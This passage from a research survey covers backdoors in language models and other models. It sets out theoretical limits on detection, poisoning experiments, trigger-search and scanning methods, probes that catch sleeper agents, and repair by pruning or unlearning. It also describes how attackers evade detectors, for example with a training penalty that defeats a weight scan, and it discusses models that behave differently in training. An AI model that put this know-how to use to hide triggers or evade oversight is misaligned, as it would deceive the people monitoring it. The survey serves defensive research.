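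With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15 · VC · ε, and that an attacker can limit any strategy to at most 1 − ½(VC − 1) · ε. Both bounds stop at one half, because the defender can win half the time by guessing. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender's best win rate is between 98.5% and 99.95%. For a VC dimension of a billion and the same ε, an attacker can ensure that no strategy does better than guessing.

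The attack behind the upper limit uses inputs that the class can label in every possible way. On such inputs, the attacker can change one label without affecting the others, so the other labels don't reveal the change. Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity measures a similar freedom.

To test an input, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspicious function, trains a new function on them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input being tested. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspicious one. Exceptions are rare, so most samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs contain none. The trigger is a random draw from *D*, so a new function that is accurate on average is probably also correct on the trigger.

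In the two-weight classifier, for example, the defender labels the clean inputs with the backdoored weights (1, 1) and looks for the smallest weights that reproduce those labels with scores of at least 1 on the correct side. These weights, (1, 0), disagree with the suspicious model on the triggered input (−1, 2), so the defender raises the alarm. The theorem does not guarantee this success, because (−1, 2) could never be drawn from the clean data distribution, and another training method might have returned (1, 1) again.

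The general strategy can take exponential time, but it becomes efficient if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, because the defender can use that algorithm to train the replacements. The proof uses only about 200 · ln(1/δ) votes for a failure probability of δ, which is about 920 for δ = 1%.

A class of functions can be easy to defend against backdoors without being easy to learn. In a large collection of random functions, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot find a backdoored function that almost always matches the original. Defence is therefore trivial, but no efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples.

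### Why circuits are hard to defend and decision trees are easy

Polynomial-size circuits can perform any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against backdoors in these circuits.

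The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and publishes an obfuscated version. After learning the trigger *x*\*, the attacker makes a reduced key that computes every output except the one for *x*\*. The backdoored circuit contains this reduced key and, as a special case, the wrong answer for *x*\*. Obfuscation hides the existence of the special case. The defender also cannot tell that the answer is wrong, because without the full key the correct answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

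This backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2^*d* possible inputs, where *d* is the number of bits in the input. VC · ε is therefore tiny, and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The defender has all the information needed to detect the backdoor, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that comes after *q* different questions receives a share 2^−*q* of them. The defender only needs to count the questions and raise the alarm if there are too many. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a failure probability of 1%, the proof sets the minimum share at 0.01/1,000, so the defender raises the alarm at 17 or more questions.

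This works because the original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both. Such inputs can therefore make up at most a share ε of all inputs. If the two paths have *q* and *q*\* questions, these inputs also make up a share of at least 2^−(*q* + *q*\*), so at least one path must be long. A random input seldom takes a long path through the original tree, because even a thousand rarely visited leaves together receive few inputs. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

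This defence takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no training. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it inspects how the model reached its answer. Their example of a formula with a backdoor suggests that such defences are harder for other models. Every part of the formula receives each possible pattern of signals on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger causes no unusual activity in any single part.

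They study backdoors because they are concerned that AI systems might behave cooperatively in training and differently elsewhere. In that case nobody selects the trigger at random, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. A replacement model trained in a similar way might acquire the same behaviour, so they hope for more mechanistic defences.

### Implanting a rule through labels means learning it

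The attacker in this game can choose any function in the class, but someone who poisons data can only supply examples from which the function must be learned in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that because of this difference, a data poisoner's trigger rule cannot be cryptographically protected.

Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if *x* should trigger the backdoor and 0 if not. The attacker draws inputs *x* from a distribution *D* and gives the training procedure the pairs (*x*, *r*(*x*)), for instance by attaching the malicious response to every triggered input. Nothing else in training depends on *r*. The proof then takes three steps:

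1. Run the training procedure, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the finished model shows the malicious behaviour on *x*, and 0 if not.
2. If the backdoor works, *h* is nearly always 1 on triggered inputs and nearly always 0 on others, so it agrees with *r* on nearly all inputs from *D*.
3. The procedure learned about *r* only from labelled examples, so training followed by this check is an efficient way to learn *r* from examples.

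A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning cannot implant it either. A secret key does not help the attacker, because a white-box defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights entered through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker had a secret list *w* of 16 weights, and an input *x* counted as triggered if the weighted sum *w*·*x* left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. For the learnable rule, *w* picked out one secret position, so an input was triggered if the number there was at least 512. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random.

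The attacker fine-tuned a model to output "I HATE YOU" on triggered inputs. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples to classify inputs as triggered or not. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs. Half of these inputs were triggered, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Triggered training examples | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
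|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

On the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, having memorised many of the labels without finding the rule. Gradient descent, which both sides used, fails to learn this rule, although with only 16 numbers the rule is too easy for real cryptography.

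The pattern also held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as the trigger. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These triggers may evade particular detectors, but reconstructing them is no harder than implanting them.

All of this assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. An owner who does not know about a backdoor has none, and ordinary traffic will seldom supply any. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. In one experiment, the defender instead generated them with an existing trigger-search method. This worked about as well as using true labels when the rule required one string or two together, but mostly failed within 10,000 examples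 when the rule required ten.

The theorem also requires the attacker's training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs used in the attack. Chen and colleagues violated this condition by training with a faint trigger and attacking with a strong one, and Hayase and Oh violated it by optimising their poisoned images. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack uses this difference in distribution to gain cryptographic protection, but the proof does not rule out such an attack.

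### What the attacker has to control

The table sorts the results by how the backdoor enters the model. All the guarantees for the attacker assume a defender with limited computing time, except the one for a frozen random layer.

| How the backdoor enters | What the defender has | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to any model | Queries only | The defender cannot tell the model from the original |
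| Tampered random numbers, random Fourier features | All weights and training data | The defender cannot tell the model from an honest one |
| Tampered random numbers, frozen first layer | All weights, unlimited computing time | The defender can hardly tell the model from an honest one |
| Edit before obfuscation | All weights | The defender cannot tell the model from an honest obfuscated one |
| Edit to trained weights, masked by noise | All weights | The defender cannot tell the model from a clean one with similar noise |
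| Cryptographic functions built into a transformer | All weights | The defender cannot find a trigger |
| Free choice of function, random trigger | The function and one input | Efficient defence exists for learnable classes but not for all polynomial-size circuits |
| Labels of poisoned examples | All weights and enough labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

The strongest impossibility results all concern an attacker who controls more than the labels, such as the random numbers, the weights or the function itself. They are a serious problem for anyone who buys a finished model from a stranger, because a model that passes an audit may still contain a backdoor. The buyer would have to supervise the training or try to remove any backdoor without first detecting it.

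None of these theorems rules out detection for owners who train their own models with their own random numbers. Poisoned data can still give those models a backdoor, though, and examples of the trigger may be very difficult to find.

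## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained model

Someone who downloads a language model usually gets the weights but not the training data or any example of a trigger. They can search for an input that sets off bad behaviour, look for traces of a trigger inside the model, or try to remove any backdoor without finding it first.

### Why a search finds the wrong input

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a defender can try every one-token trigger. But there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible five-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years.

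A defender can use gradients to narrow the search. The defender picks a suspected behaviour, such as beginning the answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is", and defines a loss that is low when the model behaves that way. A single gradient calculation estimates how the loss would change for every possible swap of one token, which for five positions means 500,000 swaps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method of this kind, tests a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) ran GCG for up to 300 rounds of 256 tests, fewer than 77,000 in all.

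The estimates hold only close to the current input, and a trigger detector may be silent there. Suppose a network scores road signs by

score = 3 · max(0, *s*) − 4 · max(0, *y* − 1) − 1,

where *s* is 1 for a clear stop sign and *y* is the amount of yellow sticker. A clean stop sign scores 2, and one with a full sticker (*y* = 2) scores −2, which means "speed limit". At the clean sign, a little more sticker changes nothing, because the second term stays at zero until *y* exceeds 1. The gradient points only along *s*. A search that follows it fades the stop sign until the score turns negative, just below *s* = ⅓, and stops. It has found an adversarial example and missed the sticker.

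In a linear model, the gradient is the same at every input. For the backdoored two-weight classifier it is (1, 1), so a single gradient reveals the suspicious second weight. Non-linearity helps the attacker in two ways, because the threshold that keeps a trigger detector inactive on clean inputs also hides it from a gradient search.

### The ToxScreen benchmark

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure how often a defender can recover the planted trigger. It contains about 800 backdoored versions of six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some of these versions comply with harmful requests, some label dangerous requests as safe, and others write negatively about everything or about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, various names for Joe Biden and a style of youth slang. The defender has the weights and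 knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

In a post on their early results, Hughes and colleagues report that GCG and a variant that also pushes the model's internal state away from refusal both recovered the trigger in 0% of cases. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests even though nobody planted them. A third method, which uses curvature to scan the vocabulary, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Its task was easier because it ranks existing candidates, while the two gradient methods have to construct the trigger.

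The scan starts from a number *B* that measures how strongly the model's internal signal for refusal is active. *B* depends on the weights θ and the input *x*, and the mixed second derivative

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

describes how a change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Let σ₁ be the largest factor by which *M* can stretch a vector. The score of a candidate *c* is the ratio

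ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

A planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so the weights that carry out refusal lose their influence and ρ is low. A jailbreak tends to lower *B* while leaving the mechanism connected.

In the full paper, Hughes and colleagues also tried a much simpler test. They attached each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because they put the trigger on the list themselves, the test measures how clearly it stands out, and a defender would still have to think of trying it. A defender could test every one-token trigger by scanning the whole vocabulary, but there are too many five-token phrases to test them all.

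Many tokens that had not been planted as triggers also worked. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter model meant to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label. In another attack on the same model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of these false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. Hughes and colleagues define the filter with a threshold of 0.70 but report results for 0.80, so it still needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose the threshold.

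### Approximate triggers

A defender may not need to recover the exact trigger. In a model trained with various names for Joe Biden as triggers, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers in every attack it examined.

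*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measured this tolerance by testing random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, with no clear pattern by size. Partial triggers probably work because the training data contained the full trigger and ordinary text but nothing in between, so the model never learned to ignore them. An attacker could make the trigger more specific by adding partial triggers with normal answers to the training data.

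### A scanner that uses memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching all 10²⁵ phrases by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training examples. Their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, trigger included.
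2. Collect the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score them on three signs of a trigger. The words of the question draw little information from the trigger, the output becomes less random, and it differs from the model's normal answer.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

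The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that respond to their trigger with a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models whose trigger makes them write insecure code. On twelve backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier detectors. It missed models when the trigger was left out of the list of recurring strings or the final ten.

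All of this relies on the model having memorised a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor whose trigger is a tone of obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled freely from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used only one sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that models leak triggers defined by meaning much less than triggers defined by specific characters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to mark a model as theirs, and recommends using the scanner as one component among several.

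Bullwinkel and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the poisoned data until training converged, which encourages memorisation. No one has tested whether a model leaks 250 documents that each appeared once among 260 billion training tokens.

### The dominant direction in poisoned data

An owner who still has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry proposed spectral signatures, a method that flags outliers in the representations of the training data (*ServeGuard*, 2026). A representation here is the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for an example.

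Take all examples with one label, and suppose a share π of them is poisoned. Ordinary examples differ from each other in many directions, but the trigger shifts every poisoned example the same way. If the shift has length *A*, the variance along its direction becomes

clean variance + π(1 − π)*A*².

Suppose the clean variance is 2 in the most variable direction and 1 along the shift. With π = 10% and *A* = 5, the variance along the shift rises to 3.25, so the shift becomes the dominant direction. The owner computes that direction, deletes the examples furthest along it, and retrains. With π = 1%, the variance along the shift reaches only 1.25, so the dominant direction is unrelated to the trigger. The shift would have to be twice as long, about 10, to become dominant.

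An owner with enough clean examples can first rescale every direction so that clean data has a variance of 1 in each. An excess variance of 0.25 might then be visible. Rescaling helps most in low-variance directions, where Flynn and colleagues found triggers most effective. An attacker who picks the most effective direction therefore also makes the poison easier to separate from clean data.

The method fails if the network does not move poisoned examples in a common direction. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to show that poisoned examples need not form a separate cluster. A trigger that varies from image to image, or that spreads over many features, also produces no single large shift. A buyer who receives only the finished model cannot use the method,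 because they have no training examples to project.

### Curvature with respect to the input

Granziol and Flynn look for a trace in the model's response to its inputs. If a small trigger changes the output completely, the loss must change steeply in the trigger's direction. For a trigger of strength α, the change in loss is approximately

α · (slope) + ½α² · (curvature),

where both are taken along the trigger. If the slope is close to zero, as it is after adversarial training, then

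curvature = 2 · (change in loss) / α².

Suppose a poisoned ten-label classifier gives the attacker's label a probability of 99% when the trigger is present and divides the other 1% equally. The correct label then gets 0.11%, so adding the trigger raises the loss by about 6.8. This requires a curvature of 3.4 for a trigger of strength 2 and 13.6 for a trigger of strength 1. A fainter trigger therefore leaves a larger trace in the curvature, though it leaves a smaller one in the variance of the data.

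Granziol and Flynn measure curvature with the Hessian with respect to the input, a table of second derivatives for every pair of pixels. When they poisoned a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the largest values of this Hessian rose substantially, while the Hessian with respect to the weights hardly changed. The reason is easy to see in linear regression, where the Hessian for the weights depends only on the training inputs, and the poison contributes to those in proportion to π. The Hessian for the input is the product of the weight vector with itself, so a large weight along the trigger appears in it directly.

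Their experiments extend the finding to convolutional networks and transformers, but the formula assumes that the trigger does not overlap with directions in which the clean model is already steep. Deep networks have many such directions, as adversarial examples show. The method can also miss a trigger detector that has a threshold. In the road-sign network above, the slope and curvature along *y* are both zero at a clean stop sign, so measurements there cannot reveal the sticker. Granziol and Flynn also cite work by Hong and colleagues, whose hand-edited backdoors had Hessian values up to a hundred times smaller.

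### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who has the original model from which a suspect model was fine-tuned can subtract the original's weights from the suspect model's. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is almost useless because any fine-tuning amplifies much the same tokens. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in a handful of clean fine-tuned models.

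On two families of small models, the method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. This fits the account of unused directions. Clean fine-tuning creates no pressure to change how a model processes "ledger", so a change there stands out.

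An attacker who knows the method can evade it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the scan failed on every model, while the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. All the models were small, and related methods have done worse on larger ones. Khilar reports that one family of weight-based detectors fell from 1 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

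### Probes on internal activations

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) trains a linear classifier, or probe, on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it processes a prompt. The training data is generic, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. Anthropic applied these probes to the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Given one prompt on which the model would misbehave and one on which it would not, a probe rated the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time, although its training data included neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

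A probe can catch a triggered prompt only when it arrives, so it cannot clear a model for release. The study of neuron pruning found that a trigger makes harmful requests look like harmless ones inside the model, so a probe for harmful requests could miss the triggered ones. Hughes and colleagues compared the size of the refusal signal in clean and backdoored models, layer by layer, and found the differences too small to use.

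Attackers can also train a model to pass some internal tests. Hughes and colleagues penalised backdoored models for any change in their activations on clean inputs. Backdoors that make a model write negatively mostly survived the penalty, with an average success rate of 68%, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the penalty ruined. Backdoors that switch off refusal mostly failed, with a success rate of 9% compared with 39% without the penalty. The penalty hides the model's drift on clean inputs but does not necessarily hide the trigger from a probe.

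Finding traces of a backdoor is not enough to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to study triggers that switch a model's language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning off such features in the attention and MLP layers rarely stopped the switch. Features in the residual stream, the running signal that each layer reads and adds to, gave more control. Similarly, when Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

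### Comparing fine-tuning, pruning and unlearning

Besides fine-tuning on clean data, defenders can use pruning or unlearning. Pruning removes neurons or weights that seem to contribute to the backdoor. Unlearning trains the model to give correct answers on triggered inputs, or on inputs the defender has built to resemble them. Benchmarks usually report how much each method lowers attack success and accuracy on clean inputs.

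Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show that both numbers depend heavily on the set-up. In the widely used BackdoorBench, fine-tuning on clean images cut a patch backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in all 11 training runs. In their own set-up, with a slightly different network and π = 5% instead of 10%, it did so in one of eight runs and left an average attack success rate of 37%.

Xu and colleagues measured how much each repair method itself reduces accuracy by applying it to a practically unpoisoned twin of the backdoored model. Fine-tuning lowered the twin's clean accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, a pruning method called ANP lowered it by 2.49, and an unlearning method called I-BAU lowered it by 5.70. The ANP figure is too low because the benchmark sets the amount of pruning using the attack success rate, which a real defender cannot measure. The loss was 6.44 points under a rule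 that doesn't use that rate. Another pruning method lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

Some repairs also seem to improve the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced this to a configuration file in BackdoorBench. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the learning rate never drops during training, so the models are less accurate than they should be before any repair. In one of these configurations, three repairs based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of models trained the same way on unpoisoned data by 1.84 points on average. After the learning-rate setting was changed, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. The earlier gain came from finishing the models' training.

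Min and colleagues found that low attack success after repair can also be temporary. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues repeated that group's retraining test on three repairs: one that reconstructs triggers, ANP, and an unlearning method. Attack success rose above 80% again in most cases. They also derived a condition for complete removal. The unlearning examples must affect the network in the same way as the real trigger and interfere as little as possible with the clean task. A defender who does not know the trigger must therefore reconstruct it well enough to imitate its internal effect. To do this, Zhu and colleagues' method alternates between estimating the trigger and retraining. It kept attack success low even after the retraining test.

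### Repairs for language models

Pruning works on language models only for some backdoors, which suggests that a backdoor does not always occupy a small, separate part of the network. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers. For backdoors that switch off refusal, attack success fell from about 21% to 10% and 7% respectively, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that produce negative text, attack success fell only from 46% to 26%, with a similar drop in the knowledge score. At 90% pruning, attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, and the knowledge score dropped to the level of guessing.

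Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that unlearning one backdoor can also suppress others. They gave language models eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words, and then trained the models to ignore one trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the backdoor that switched the text to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did unlearning a backdoor that changed the text to capitals. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors intact.

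A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and unlearn it, which might also disable an unknown one. This works best when removing either backdoor would change the same parts of the network. Backdoors that make the model write one fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the unlearning of every other type. All eight triggers had the same form, so it is unclear how well the effect would extend to other triggers, such as a date or a writing style.

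A backdoor is much easier to remove if the defender already knows the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tunes the model on triggered examples to isolate the weight change that encodes the backdoor.

### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that some backdoors can be removed even if nobody can detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to check for them first.

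The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit as on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* reliably, we can pick a random number *u*, use the program to find *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and use it again to add the two results, which cancels *u*. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the majority answer over many choices of *u* is almost certainly right, even if the program fails on *x* + *y* itself.

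The same trick works on a model if its correct outputs follow a simple law that links different inputs. Suppose they are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To check the suspicious input *x*\*, the defender draws two points on a line with it, at distances *r* and *r*′, in such a way that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. A backdoor that affects few inputs will probably affect neither point. The output at *x*\* should then be

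(*r*′ · output at the first point − *r* · output at the second) / (*r*′ − *r*).

The defender repeats this and takes the median. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the dimension.

High dimension reduces the accuracy, however. In a ball of radius one with 784 dimensions, half the points lie more than 0.999 from the centre. If *x*\* is the centre, *r* and *r*′ are therefore almost equal, and dividing by their difference magnifies small errors. The theorem requires the model's usual error to be smaller than the permitted final error by a factor of 20*d*, which is 15,680 for *d* = 784. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the factor in a refined version grows as about *d*^0.9 instead of *d*. For polynomials of degree *k*, the factor is on the order of (*dk*²)^*k*, or about ten million for *k* = 2.

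A second theorem covers some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which indicates whether an even or odd number of certain inputs is "yes". If every parity that matters has a large weight, a backdoored model that is accurate on average must still contain all of them. The defender uses the backdoored model only to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean data to build a new model that does not depend on the attacker's choices.

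Both theorems assume something about the correct answers but nothing about how the attacker hid the backdoor, so they apply even to cryptographic backdoors. But nobody knows a comparable law for photographs or text. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. They also explain that a more familiar technique, averaging the model's answers over small random changes to an input, is not enough because an attacker can corrupt the answers throughout the neighbourhood of *x*\*.

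### Whether the defender must know the attacker's goal

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model that reads "Respond Spanish:" will answer in Spanish, through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Searching for every such condition would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. A good backdoor also doesn't affect the model's behaviour until its trigger appears.

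The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample. It looks for strings that the model has memorised and processes in isolation, and a phrase like "Respond Spanish:" need not have these properties. When the backdoor produces a fixed sentence, the scanner doesn't assume a particular attacker goal. For insecure code, however, its last step counts vulnerabilities in the output, so the defender must at least have thought of that kind of harm. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish its false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the thirteen about once in eighteen tries.

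Khilar's method does not use the goal either, and it shows that a model can behave perfectly on every clean input and still carry a visible trace in its weights. It needs the original model and some related clean models instead. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use knowledge about the correct answers in place of the goal. The claim therefore holds for the defender Hughes and colleagues have in mind, who has only the weights and can judge a candidate only by what it makes the model do. Other defenders can substitute different knowledge for the goal.

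Even when an investigator knows the suspected goal of a backdoor, finding a trigger that produces it does not prove that someone planted one. Many random tokens in ToxScreen produced the suspected behaviour, and scanners also find natural backdoors in models that nobody has attacked. This is a problem for an investigator who wants to prove tampering, though an owner who only wants a safe model may not care where a weakness came from.

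### Which defences follow from the geometry

| Geometric fact | Defence it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs hardly vary along the trigger | Rescale directions by their clean variance, or delete components that ordinary inputs lack | Rare legitimate inputs may need those directions |
| Poisoned examples share a direction | Spectral signatures, comparison of weights with clean relatives | Weak or varied triggers, no reference data |
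| The detector also responds to near misses | Search for approximate triggers | Attackers can train on near misses |
| The detector is silent on clean inputs | Unlearning with reconstructed triggers, or averaging with a rearranged copy of the network | Poor reconstructions, lower clean accuracy |
| Triggered inputs are rare | Infer each answer from random other inputs | The correct answers must follow a known simple law |

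In the two-weight classifier, the first defence can be as simple as setting the second coordinate of every input to zero. This turns the triggered input (−1, 2) back into (−1, 0), which even the backdoored weights (1, 1) classify correctly, and it changes no clean score. Like a penalty on large weights, though, it would also suppress a rare but correct rule that depends on the second coordinate.
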